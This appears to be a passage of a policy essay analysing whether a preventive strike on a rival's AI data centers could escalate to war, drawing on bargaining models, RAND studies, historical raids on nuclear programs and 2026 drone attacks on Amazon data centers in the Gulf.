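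China already suspects the United States of disguising offensive plans. In a policy paper that Arms Control Today analyzed, it accused the United States of deliberately blurring the line between missile defense and strategic offense, and said it was improving its own early warning, command and control, and rapid response. In a crisis, better warning might show Chinese leaders that six missiles were coming rather than six hundred, but faster response would leave them less time to find out that a first report was wrong.

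### The pressure to hit back

Even if Chinese leaders correctly concluded that the raid was limited, they would have strong reasons to retaliate. The strike would probably have killed Chinese citizens on Chinese soil, which any government would find hard to leave unanswered. They would also want to deter another strike. If China rebuilt the data center without having retaliated for the first attack, the United States would have little reason not to bomb the new one as well.

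China would find it hard to respond proportionately by destroying an American data center, because most are across the Pacific, where few of its conventional weapons can reach. An intercontinental missile with a conventional warhead might reach one, but in flight it would look like a nuclear missile. China could more easily hit American ships, or bases in Guam and Japan. This would kill American troops, and an attack on Japan would bring in a US ally with its own armed forces. Retaliation can also spread to many targets, as Iran's did in 2026. Vogt and Kollars describe how Iran struck both US bases and civilian infrastructure across the Middle East after the United States and Israel attacked its military and leaders that February. The civilian targets included the Amazon sites.

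China could also retaliate without firing a weapon, by restricting exports of rare-earth metals, as it did in 2025, launching cyberattacks on American networks, or expelling American companies. Its leaders might prefer this if they thought they would lose a war, or if they wanted other countries to see the United States as the aggressor. It would offer a way out of the crisis only if they could present it at home as a sufficient response.

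If China struck an American base, Americans would die, and the president would face the same pressure to retaliate that Chinese leaders had faced a day earlier. Each government could believe it was only restoring the balance. The American military would then want to destroy the launchers that had fired on the base.

### How it could become nuclear

A conventional exchange could raise the risk of nuclear war because China's Rocket Force operates both conventional and nuclear missiles, and some of its launchers can fire either kind. American strikes on conventional launchers and their command posts could therefore destroy nuclear missiles or cut leaders off from them, even if Washington didn't intend this. China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first, but leaders who believed they were losing their ability to retaliate might decide that they had to use the weapons while they still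 could, or at least visibly prepare them for use, which would frighten the Americans in turn.

A government could also use nuclear weapons deliberately because it was losing a conventional war. *From Catastrophic Stability to Optimal Instability* (Keay and Peters, 2026) reports that an exercise called Azure Dragon found that a limited nuclear war could grow out of intense conventional fighting between the United States and China over Taiwan. The paper is a brief for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and it argues for more American nuclear forces in the region, so the finding suits its case. The exercise was also about a war that was already large, so it supports the last step of Hartung's argument but doesn't show how often a raid on a data center would grow into such a war.

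AI might make this last step more likely. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) lists several ways. Faster, more automated warfare leaves less time to decide in a crisis. Weaker nuclear states that are losing ground might delegate launch decisions to machines, and the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating them. Some analysts worry that advanced AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missiles, or build an impenetrable missile defense. Rendall and his co-authors write that these worries could make states quicker to attack even if they were unfounded. A strike on a data center would reinforce them, since the attacker would have just shown that it considered AI decisive enough to justify bombing.

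James Fearon, a political scientist, is much less worried about the technology because he thinks AGI will not let any state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues that RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House commissioned, he argues that nobody could rehearse such an attack under real conditions. The defender could also use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably, keep critical systems off outside networks, or find other ways to deliver a warhead. If he is right, a state with huge advantages from AGI still could not safely invade a nuclear power. That would remove much of the reason for a preventive strike and give both sides a powerful reason to stop once fighting starts.

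But as Karl Mueller points out in the same collection, a state could attack because it fears that a rival is about to become capable of an AGI-enabled disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically infeasible. Fearon's argument makes war less likely only to the extent that the people giving the orders accept it.

### Cyber and kinetic attacks

Most of these steps depend on the attack being visible. According to Kreps and colleagues' summary of Mueller's chapter, a large kinetic strike would be obvious, but the victim might never trace a cyberattack, sabotage or an assassination. Mueller treats this as a problem for deterrence, because a state can't credibly threaten to punish an attacker it can't identify. Once an attack has happened, though, the same uncertainty helps to contain the conflict. After a visible strike, a government would have to explain to the public why it wasn't responding,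 but a government that suspects hackers ruined its training run can investigate for months, accuse nobody, or retaliate quietly.

Hacking also doesn't require shooting down aircraft or destroying radars to reach the target, but it may not do enough damage. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* notes that cyberattacks have done their victims great harm but have never disabled a whole society, even in the war in Ukraine, where Russia had every reason to use its full cyber capabilities.

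Cyberattacks carry their own risk of escalation. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that its enemy had already broken into its systems. It would then overestimate its strength and bargain too hard. An intrusion meant only for a data center could also spread to a power grid or a military network, where the victim might mistake it for preparation for war.

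### Why a state might strike anyway

States do start wars they know will hurt them, so a strike could happen even though all this makes it look foolish. Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) argues that because war destroys lives and property, there should nearly always be a peaceful settlement that gives both sides more than they could expect from fighting. It offers two main explanations for why they may fail to reach one. The first is that each government knows things about its own strength that the other doesn't, and has reason to bluff. The second is that they can find a good settlement but can't trust each other to keep it.

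Countries may not be able to trust each other to keep a deal. This is called the commitment problem, and it is worst when power is shifting. Suppose China is about to become far stronger than the United States. It could offer generous terms today in return for being left alone, but once it was stronger it could demand new terms, and nothing would force it to honor the old ones. Knowing this, the United States might prefer to fight now, even if neither side was mistaken about anything or enjoyed war.

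Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) states how large the shift has to be. Two states divide a benefit worth 1 each year, and each values next year's benefits at a fraction δ of this year's, so the whole stream is worth B = 1/(1 − δ). Call the declining state D and the rising state R. Let M_D(t) be what D can expect from fighting this year, and M_R(t+1) what R could expect from fighting next year. If D waits, R can give it at most the entire benefit this year. From next year on, R will insist on at least M_R(t+1), because it could get that by force. Waiting is therefore worth at most B − δ × M_R(t+1) to D, and no deal can prevent war if

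M_D(t) > B − δ × M_R(t+1).

Moving the terms around gives the form in which the condition is easiest to interpret:

δ × M_R(t+1) − M_R(t) > B − [M_D(t) + M_R(t)].

The left side is how much R's power grows, and the right side is the total losses the two states avoid by not fighting. War occurs when the left side is larger.

In an invented example, δ is 0.9, so B is 10. The winner of a war takes everything, each side loses 1 by fighting, and this year each has an even chance of winning. D can then expect 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 from fighting now. If AGI would raise R's chance of winning to 90 percent by next year, R could expect 9 − 1 = 8 from a war then, and the best deal D can hope for now is worth 10 − 0.9 × 8 = 2.8. That is less than 4, so D attacks. If R's chance would rise only to 60 percent, D's best deal is worth 5.5, which is more than 4, so peace is possible. D does better by attacking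 if R's chance would rise above about 77 percent.

The speed of the shift and the losses from war in this example both matter for the argument about data centers. If R's chances rose from 50 to 90 percent over four years, by ten points a year, the condition would not hold in any of those years. If each side lost 4 by fighting instead of 1, as it might in a nuclear war, D could expect only 1 from attacking and would take almost any deal, even with the jump to 90 percent. So nuclear weapons make a deliberate war over AGI much less attractive. They do less to discourage a limited strike, because the state ordering it hopes to stop the shift without a war. The government most likely to order such a strike is one that is too confident about keeping the fighting limited.

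In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the commitment problem to an American lead in AI. They add two reasons why promises of good behavior would be hard to believe. A penalty large enough to make the United States keep its promises today might seem trivial once AI had made the country vastly richer and stronger. Leaders also change their minds or are replaced, so even if one president's promise is sincere, other countries have little assurance about the next president. Patell and Guest also doubt that rivals would carefully distinguish American companies from the American state. When Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program learned to beat the best human players at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers consistently took it as a sign of American national power. Rivals could similarly see a commercial project as a government bid for dominance.

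They conclude, less gloomily, that a rival would risk a nuclear war only if it believed that AI can bring lasting dominance, that the United States is about to get it, and that Washington would use it to threaten the rival's survival. A rival that doubts any of these has less reason to take that risk, and modest reassurance might then be enough to dissuade it.

### When preventive attack becomes likely

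RAND's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) is the most systematic treatment of the question. It sets out the conditions under which AGI might tempt a state to attack and applies them to three scenarios. It examines what would follow politically if AI progress continued, leaving aside whether AGI is technically feasible. Clark (2025), a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, quotes the four variables it uses in his newsletter, *Import AI 430*.

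The first factor is how the balance of power is expected to shift. As in Powell's model, a large and fast shift is more dangerous than a small or slow one, and it matters whether the loser could catch up later. If AGI spread slowly through economies and armed forces, like most earlier technologies, a lagging state would have time to respond without attacking. The political scientist Sarah Kreps disagrees about speed, arguing in her chapter of the RAND and Perry World House collection that the main danger is the long, ambiguous period before AGI, when states can't tell how far their rivals have got. She thinks a faster and more open race might be more stable. The two views are partly compatible. Fast progress shortens the time in which governments have to guess, but if one state gets far ahead during that time, the sudden shift in power could make the other want to attack.

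Whether a leader decides to attack also depends on how well the available means of prevention would work, which is limited by what a strike can achieve and what spies can find out. If bombing would delay China by only a few months, a leader who wants to stop China's rise for good has less reason to try it.

The third variable is the harm an attacker risks by using those means, which includes everything in the sequence above, from lost aircraft to nuclear war. The risk differs greatly between a cyberattack and an air raid, so a state that feels threatened may act without choosing the most violent option. Owners of AI infrastructure can also change the risk. Burdette and Demelash suggest dispersing, hardening and duplicating data centers, so that an attacker would have to do much more and would still achieve much less. This is nearly the opposite of the MAIM proposal that states keep their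 projects vulnerable.

The fourth variable is whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable, whether through war or through intolerable demands from a stronger rival. The United States does not consider bombing British data centers, although Britain has good AI researchers and nuclear weapons, because it does not expect such a conflict with Britain. A president who thinks war with China is coming anyway will see less to lose in starting it early.

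Burdette and Demelash judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. The odds of a preventive attack are highest if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first. Even then, leaders would have to believe that an enemy was committed to their destruction, that force could stop it, and that they could avoid a general war. Burdette and Demelash warn that leaders who believed all of this might take the risk of attacking.

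If each of those four beliefs had an independent chance of one in two, all four would occur together about 6 percent of the time. But they are probably not independent, because a leader who accepts the most dramatic forecasts about AGI is likely to accept a dramatic account of Chinese intentions too, and to have advisers who agree. Whether the overall probability is low depends on how often those beliefs occur together.

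The final version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, also keeps the finding that a state would be more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to keep a rival from gaining one, which bears directly on Stokes. A plausible reason is that a state that already has AGI is stronger and may expect the victim to be unable to retaliate effectively. In the scenario that drew the headlines, Washington would be trying to stop a Chinese breakthrough, which is the less likely case. It is more likely that the United States would bomb China after getting AGI itself, to remain the only country with it, and such an attack would be harder to defend as self-protection.

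Clark describes a dilemma for people who, like him, think AI will be extremely powerful. Keeping governments ignorant of this seems irresponsible, but if the analysis is right, convincing them makes them more willing to attack. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use the same point to argue against the United States racing to build superintelligence. If superintelligence would give the winner a decisive military advantage, and states put their survival first, then racing toward it gives the other side a reason to fight. Rejecting the assumption of decisive advantage avoids this conclusion, but it also removes much of the reason to race.

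### What war games and models add

No state has yet bombed a rival's AGI project, so researchers rely partly on exercises. In RAND's series *The Day After AGI*, participants simulate a meeting of the National Security Council Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that prepares national security decisions for the president, and recommend how the US government should respond to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. Other scenarios in the series include Cyber Surprise. Rich Girven of RAND says the purpose is to bring structured feedback to a field that is still largely speculative.

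The result most relevant to escalation comes from another scenario, Two Moonshots. Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, found that the advice players gave depended on how much time they thought the government had, which depended on what they understood by AGI. Those who thought it would give a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have required bypassing the government's usual procedures. This is worrying because the people most inclined to use force would also be the most eager to skip the procedures that let a skeptical analyst say the Chinese site might be an ordinary cloud service, or a general explain how many air defense batteries the raid would have to destroy.

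A separate board game about the AI race, described in Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), usually has four teams, including governments such as China and the United States. In the game, governments that believe they are falling behind sometimes take military action to stop the leader from deploying radically transformative AI. The game's developers say this concern has been rising.

Exercises like these can show what informed people consider reasonable in a given scenario, and they can turn up options and misunderstandings that nobody had thought of. They can't show how likely an attack is, because the players know that nobody will die, they choose from what the designers offer, and a few runs are too few to estimate a rate. The designers also settle in advance what real leaders would argue about most, since a game about the day after AGI assumes that AGI has arrived.

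Mathematical models have a similar limit. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a paper for RAND, begins with a one-round prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both cooperated. The United States and China would get the most economic growth from mutual cooperation, but they end up sabotaging each other. Root then adds AGI "wonder weapons", repeated rounds and the possibility of pre-emptive strikes, and each makes the competition fiercer and less stable. The effect of repetition is somewhat surprising, because in many versions of the game it helps cooperation by letting players punish cheating later. When Root also counts dangers that grow for everyone, such as misuse or AI that its makers cannot control, cooperation can become worthwhile again.

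In the model, having the option to strike makes the situation less stable even before anyone uses it, which supports Hartung in one respect. But sabotage beats the other options in the first round because of the payoffs Root assigns to it. A reader who thinks sabotage would achieve little, or have much greater drawbacks, may get a different result with different payoffs.

### How much risk of war would be worth it

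The same is true of the decision to strike. The following rule puts the earlier comparison of expected losses in general form, and the numbers that illustrate it are again invented. A strike pays only if

(fall in AI risk) × (loss from an AI disaster) > (added chance of war) × (loss from the war).

Suppose an AI project has a 10 percent chance of ending in disaster and a strike would reduce it to 7 percent. If the AI disaster and the war would be equally bad, the strike is worth it only if it adds less than 3 percentage points to the chance of war. If the AI disaster would be ten times worse, the limit rises to 30 points. Other assumptions move it just as far:

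| AI risk without and with the strike | AI loss compared with war loss | Highest acceptable added chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| 10% to 7% | half as large | 1.5% |
| 10% to 7% | equal | 3% |
| 10% to 7% | ten times as large | 30% |
| 10% to 9.5% | equal | 0.5% |
| 10% to 9.5% | ten times as large | 5% |
| 10% to 11% | any | none |

Yudkowsky's inputs belong near the high end, since he expects extinction, which is worse than a very large nuclear war. In Stokes's scenario, the main harm would be Chinese dominance. Many Americans might consider that terrible and still prefer it to losing their cities, so the ratio could be below one. The last row covers the possibility that the strike backfires, for example because China starts a secret crash program that neglects safety. A strike that makes the AI danger worse isn't justified, however low the chance of war.

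The right-hand side of the comparison is no easier to estimate. Suppose there is an 80 percent chance that China would retaliate militarily, a 25 percent chance that the exchange would then grow into a major war, and a 20 percent chance that a major war would go nuclear. The risk of nuclear war is then 4 percent, which is above the 3 percent limit. If the middle figure were 15 percent, the risk would be 2.4 percent and the strike would pass the test. The decision depends on whether that figure is 15 or 25 percent, and nobody has evidence good enough to tell. The calculation also makes the strike look better than it should, because it ignores deaths in a major war that stays conventional.

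A strike that only causes a delay would also have to be repeated. If each strike carried a 4 percent chance of nuclear war, three would carry a combined chance of about 11.5 percent. Later strikes might well be riskier, since China would have moved its air defenses and reached a conclusion about American intentions.

Hartung and the advocates of force could therefore agree on every step from a raid to nuclear war and still disagree about whether to strike, because they weigh the danger from AI differently. More research on escalation would narrow the uncertainty about the risk of war, but much of the dispute is about how dangerous AI is.

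### Can the threat do the work?

Advocates may answer that the comparison assumes bombs will fall, when the purpose of a threat is to avoid having to carry it out. A 2023 objection to Yudkowsky's proposal reverses the roles to show why such a threat might fail. Suppose Xi Jinping decided that AI threatened human survival and gave the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China would bomb data centers in Silicon Valley. Almost nobody would expect Washington to comply. It would suspect a bluff, and it would fear that giving in would invite another ultimatum from China or any other country that had seen the first one succeed.

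The United States would more likely speed up its AI work, in the hope of defending itself, and hide its data centers. When the six months ended, China could either back down, having gained nothing, or attack and perhaps start a nuclear war. The ultimatum would have raised the risk of war without lowering the risk from AI, and might have raised that risk too. The same argument applies if the United States makes the threat, so anyone who accepts it about how an American president would react should accept it about a Chinese president as well.

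Defenders reply that Yudkowsky was describing how to enforce a treaty, and that governments have always been ready to back important agreements with force. The second point is only partly true, because states keep most treaties so that others will keep them too, or because they fear economic sanctions. The reply also doesn't cover a nuclear power that never signed. Such a country would face much the same ultimatum as in the example, but it would come from a large coalition, so it would be more believable and harder to denounce as one rival's bid for advantage.

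The better reply is that nobody has to carry out a threat that is clear and believed, which is the idea behind MAIM as Hendrycks and colleagues describe it. How much this helps depends on how often the target complies. Suppose compliance would lower AI risk by 3 percentage points, while carrying out the threat would lead to nuclear war one time in five and would not lower AI risk. Suppose also that both disasters are equally bad. If the target complies nine times out of ten, the threat lowers AI risk by 2.7 points on average and adds 2 points of war risk, so it is just worthwhile. If the target complies one time in a hundred, the rate assumed in the objection, the threat lowers AI risk by 0.03 points and adds almost 20 points of war risk.

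The economist Thomas Schelling distinguished in 1966 between deterring someone from an action and compelling them to stop one already under way. Compelling is usually harder, because the target has to reverse course in public and give up something it already has. Nuclear deterrence is mostly meant to keep states from launching attacks they have not begun, whereas the imagined Chinese ultimatum would require a government to close a flourishing industry. A warning against one specific future step, such as letting AI systems take over AI research entirely, would be closer to ordinary deterrence, provided both sides could recognize the step. The warning would also have to come early, because both countries are already building large AI data centers, and each new one makes a threat against them more like an order to stop.

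## What earlier attacks on nuclear sites and data centers show

Several governments have had to decide whether to bomb a rival's nuclear program before it produced a weapon. Some attacked and others did not, and these cases are the best evidence on whether a preventive strike starts a war. Since March 2026, armed forces have also attacked data centers, first in the Gulf and then in Ukraine and Russia.

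The nuclear cases probably overstate what bombing would achieve against AI, because developers can restore an AI model from a backup copy, unlike a wrecked reactor.

### Israel's raids on Iraq and Syria

On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16 fighters bombed Osirak, a French-built research reactor outside Baghdad that Iraq had not yet started up. The raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Iran had bombed the site the previous September without doing much damage. The UN Security Council condemned the Israeli raid, and Iraq did not retaliate. Iraq had a large army, but it was almost nine months into a war with Iran, and it had no border with Israel and few ways to reach it. Iraq did fire missiles at Israeli cities in 1991, but during a war that began with its invasion of Kuwait.

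It is harder to say whether the raid slowed Iraq's progress toward a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer reexamined the question in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi sources that had become available since the 1980s, including accounts by scientists who worked on the program. She found that Iraq had no organized weapons program before the raid. Its scientists were gradually moving toward the option of a bomb, but without firm orders or an adequate budget. Osirak was also poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, partly because French technicians and international inspectors would have been watching it.

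The raid convinced Saddam Hussein that he needed a bomb, and he set up a secret program to get one. It also pushed his scientists away from plutonium and toward enriching uranium, which was technically harder and took longer. The secret program was badly run, but Braut-Hegghammer concludes that within a decade it had brought Iraq to the threshold of a nuclear weapon.

Khidir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who had defected, said in a 2003 television interview that the program had grown from 400 people and about $400 million invested before the raid to 7,000 people and $10 billion afterwards. Other Iraqi scientists have accused Hamza of exaggerating, so his figures are rough at best, but they are consistent with Braut-Hegghammer's finding that the program expanded after the raid.

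Defenders of the raid can correctly reply that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. A delay can be valuable if something else ends the program before it produces a bomb, as the 1991 war and the inspections that followed did in Iraq. Braut-Hegghammer's sources can't show what Saddam would have done with a working Osirak. He might have ordered a bomb a few years later anyway, in which case the raid changed only how Iraq pursued one.

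Israel's second raid went more smoothly. On 6 September 2007 its aircraft destroyed a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria, which American officials later identified as a nearly finished reactor built with North Korean help. Syria had missiles that could reach Israeli cities and chemical warheads to put on them, but it did not retaliate. Israel did not publicly acknowledge the raid until 2018, and Syria denied that the building had been a reactor and cleared away the ruins. Because neither government admitted what had happened, President Bashar al-Assad had no public humiliation to avenge. Syria is not known to have rebuilt the reactor, and from 2011 it was in a civil war.

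An attacker could hardly count on the same silence after bombing a large Chinese data center. Commercial satellites would photograph the damage, and if the site also served customers, they would notice the outage within minutes.

### The attacks on Iran

Israel attacked Iran on 13 June 2025. It hit the nuclear sites at Natanz and Isfahan, air defenses, and missile forces, and killed senior commanders and nuclear scientists. On 22 June, American B-2 bombers dropped 14 of the largest bunker-busting bombs in the US arsenal on Natanz and on Fordow, an enrichment plant inside a mountain, while a submarine fired cruise missiles at Isfahan.

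Iran had no nuclear weapons, and Israel had already weakened its air defenses and its Lebanese ally Hezbollah the year before. Iran still fired several hundred ballistic missiles and about a thousand drones at Israel, killing around 30 people. It responded more mildly to the American strike, firing missiles at the Al Udeid air base in Qatar after giving advance notice, and nobody died. By the time a ceasefire began on 24 June, about a thousand people had died in Iran.

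The twelve days before the ceasefire were a war by any ordinary standard, and Israel did most of the fighting against Iran. Iran's restraint toward the United States therefore does not prove that a strong state can bomb a weaker one's nuclear sites without much risk, though people often cite it as proof.

A leaked early assessment by the US Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attack had delayed Iran's program by months, while the Pentagon later said one to two years. Just before the attack, international inspectors estimated that Iran held about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for around ten bombs after further enrichment. Afterwards, they could not verify where the uranium was.

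The United States and Israel attacked again about eight months later, on 28 February 2026, which was sooner than the Pentagon's estimate would suggest, and Iran struck Israel and the Gulf states that host American bases. By June, the war had killed at least 7,000 people, mostly in Iran and Lebanon, according to The Business Times' *US, Iran envoys head for talks, Israeli strikes continue after ceasefire* (2026). A ceasefire that month was meant to lead to 60 days of talks, but Trump declared the ceasefire over on 10 July, as CNA's *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (2026) reported.

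In November, Iran and the United States still had no settlement. The Korea Times' *Araqchi says Iran wants diplomacy to end war; Trump says terms unacceptable* (2026) describes a conflict that had disrupted shipping, raised energy prices worldwide and drawn in countries across the region. Two rounds of bombing were supposed to settle the dispute over Iran's enriched uranium, but Iran's foreign minister was still insisting that it stay in the country.

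The United States and Israel attacked Iran's armed forces and leaders from the start of the 2026 war, so it isn't an example of a small raid growing into a large war. It is more relevant to judging the June 2025 strikes, which were a contained success only if events after the ceasefire are left out.

### Attacks that governments considered and dropped

China was the target in the first two of these cases. In 1963 and 1964 officials under presidents Kennedy and Johnson studied ways to stop it from getting a bomb, including air strikes, sabotage and raids by commandos from Taiwan. William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson reconstructed the episode from declassified documents in *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (2000–01). In July 1963 Kennedy's envoy in Moscow sounded out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting against the Chinese program, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

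China could not strike the United States, but it had a huge army and could have attacked Taiwan or renewed the fighting in Korea. A 1964 State Department study also concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power much. That September, President Johnson's senior advisers decided that they would rather see China test a bomb than have the United States launch an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb a month later.

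American intelligence analysts had expected China to test a plutonium bomb, but the test revealed that China had used enriched uranium, from a plant the analysts did not think was ready. A raid on the plutonium works might have started a war without preventing the test.

In 1969 the Soviet Union threatened to attack China. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought over an island in a border river that March, and in August a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official over lunch how the United States would react if the Soviets destroyed China's nuclear facilities. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, but it had few nuclear weapons and could not be sure any would survive a first strike. However, it had a vast population and an army that could tie down an invader for years.

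Historians disagree about whether the Soviet Union intended to carry out its threats. Michael Gerson argued in *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010) that it used them to push China into border talks, which began that October. But China's leaders had become so afraid of a surprise attack that they left Beijing just before the talks opened and put their forces on alert, including their few nuclear missiles. The Soviet Union never attacked, and China's nuclear program continued.

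This case is the closest of the three to a strike on China today, because it is the only one in which the target already had nuclear weapons. Both governments stepped back, which is somewhat encouraging. But hints about a strike on nuclear facilities were enough to make a nuclear state prepare its weapons, even though no facility was bombed.

North Korea had no proven bomb in 1994, but it had thousands of artillery pieces, many of them within range of Seoul. That spring its engineers began unloading the Yongbyon reactor's fuel, from which they could extract plutonium for several weapons. The Pentagon drew up a plan to destroy the site. William Perry, the secretary of defense, believed that the raid would succeed but would probably lead to a general war. The journalist Don Oberdorfer reports in *The Two Koreas* that American commanders expected such a war to cause 52,000 US and 490,000 South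 Korean military casualties in its first 90 days.

Former president Jimmy Carter then flew to Pyongyang and returned with the outline of a deal. Under the agreement signed that October, North Korea froze plutonium production at Yongbyon for about eight years, until 2002, though it secretly worked on uranium enrichment in the meantime. The freeze lasted far longer than the one-to-two-year delay that the Pentagon claimed for the 2025 bombing of Iran, but it did not end North Korea's program either, and the country tested a bomb in 2006.

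### Who attacks nuclear programs

Case studies don't show how the rivals who consider bombing differ from the many who never do. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps collected data on pairs of countries from 1941 to 2000, recording for each year whether one attacked the other's nuclear facilities or seriously considered it. They then tested statistically which features of a pair made this more likely.

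They found that a state was more likely to attack or consider attacking if it had fought the other country before, if the other country was highly autocratic, and if the two had divergent foreign policy interests. In other words, governments worry much more about a particular enemy getting the bomb than about the bomb spreading in general. China is highly autocratic, and its foreign policy interests diverge from those of the United States. The two countries also fought each other in Korea, although that war ended more than seventy years ago.

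Most of the actual attacks in those decades came during wars. The Allies attacked a heavy-water plant in German-occupied Norway, Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's unfinished reactors at Bushehr in the 1980s, and the United States bombed Iraqi nuclear sites in 1991. Because these wars had already begun, the attacks can't show whether a raid would start one. Kreps and Fuhrmann's *Attacking the Atom* (2011) found that some attacks delayed the target's nuclear program and others achieved little.

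### The attacks on Amazon in the Gulf

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, the day after the war with Iran began, Iranian Shahed drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates, as NDTV's *Why Iran's Drone Strikes On Data Centres Signal A New War Frontier* describes. Another drone came down near a third data center, in Bahrain. All three belonged to Amazon's cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS). Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* reported on 3 March that AWS had confirmed the hits and expected a prolonged recovery.

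*Clouds of war* (2026), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls the attack on the Amazon sites the first documented case of armed forces deliberately targeting commercial data centers. The word "commercial" matters because Microsoft reported in 2022 that a Russian cruise missile attack had targeted a Ukrainian government data center early in the invasion. The Amazon sites were general cloud facilities, and nothing suggests that anyone was training an advanced AI model there.

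AWS divides its network into regions, and each region into at least three zones. A zone consists of one or more data centers with their own power and cooling, and the zones of a region lie up to 100 kilometers apart. Customers can spread their work over several zones, so that the others carry on if one fails. According to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers*, this design can survive the loss of one zone, but not a coordinated attack on several. The damage developed as follows:

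| | United Arab Emirates | Bahrain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Drones hit two sites, and two of three zones fail. | A drone explodes near one site, and one zone loses power. |
| March and April | Repairs continue. | Further drone attacks disrupt service. In April a second zone fails and the whole region goes offline. |
| 15 September | AWS gives up on data held only in one zone, and keeps working on the other two. | AWS gives up on all data held only in the region, and promises its next update for early 2027. |

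The strikes damaged the buildings and cut off the power, and water from the fire-suppression systems caused further damage. The failures affected basic cloud services, such as virtual computers, file storage and databases. Three of the largest banks in the Emirates, two payments firms, and the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem reported disruptions. The journalist Roman Kutuzov, citing The Guardian, writes that millions of people in Dubai and Abu Dhabi woke up unable to pay for a taxi, order food or check their bank balance on their phones.

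The strikes had little effect outside the Gulf. *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (Associated Press, via WTOP News, 2026) contrasts this with earlier AWS software failures, which caused outages around the world.

Recovery took much longer than the early announcements implied. Within days AWS was reporting progress in the Emirates. On 24 March it confirmed that drone attacks had disrupted its service in Bahrain again (Arab News, *Amazon's cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks*, 2026). On 30 April it said that restoring both regions would take several months, and it stopped billing customers there (Arab News, *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months*, 2026). In September it admitted that some of the data was permanently lost (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left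 customer data beyond recovery*, 2026). Most customers had already moved elsewhere, using backups where they had them.

A few drones put large computing facilities out of service for more than six months. The drones were far cheaper than the missiles an attacker would need to reach a site deep inside China. But only data stored in a single place was permanently lost, which supports the view that bombing destroys computing power for a while and leaves a well-protected model intact.

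#### Iran's reasons

Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps said it had chosen the Bahrain site because AWS hosted American military work there, and AWS declined to comment. A few days after the strikes, Iran's state-run Fars news agency said they were meant to expose such centers' support for enemy military and intelligence activities. UNIDIR found no public information on whether these sites were contributing to military operations. An American military contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said that classified government work stays in facilities inside the United States, but that contractors' data might have been affected.

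Economic pressure is at least as plausible a motive. The journalist David Goldman describes the attacks as part of a wider Iranian strategy of answering military force with economic pain, which also included strikes on refineries, oil exports and tourist attractions in neighboring countries. Iran could have had both military and economic motives, and a government that wanted to hurt the Gulf economies would have good reason to describe its targets as military.

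#### The response and the later threats

UNN's *Data centers have become new strategic targets in the Middle East war*, citing Bloomberg, reports that both the United States and Israel also hit data centers in Tehran linked to the Revolutionary Guards. Goldman describes a single American attack and calls it a response to Iran's, while NDTV says only that American or Israeli forces reportedly hit one center in March. The accounts agree that at least one data center was hit, but they give too little detail to show that the Amazon strikes were the reason.

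Iran soon threatened other companies too. On 31 March its state media named American firms including Microsoft, Google, Apple and Nvidia as targets. Days later Iran threatened Stargate UAE, a planned AI campus in Abu Dhabi backed by OpenAI and others. TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) describes the campus as a $30 billion project. On 21 July the Revolutionary Guards said they had destroyed Amazon's main site in Bahrain with cruise missiles, in retaliation for an American strike on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant. Nobody has independently confirmed this, and the outage isn't evidence for or against it because Amazon's Bahrain region was already offline.

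If the claim is true, Iran responded to an attack on a nuclear plant by attacking a data center. Neither earlier attacks on nuclear sites nor most writing about strikes on AI data centers gave reason to expect that response.

The Council on Foreign Relations article *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, by Connor Martin, reports that the threats continued in October, when Iran's security chief said data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. Martin adds that the Emirates were reportedly reviewing the plans for Stargate UAE. That review may be the best evidence so far that threatening data centers can slow the building of AI infrastructure. But the Emirates are a small state with foreign investors, and a government that thinks its survival depends on AI would be much harder to deter.

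### Russia and Ukraine

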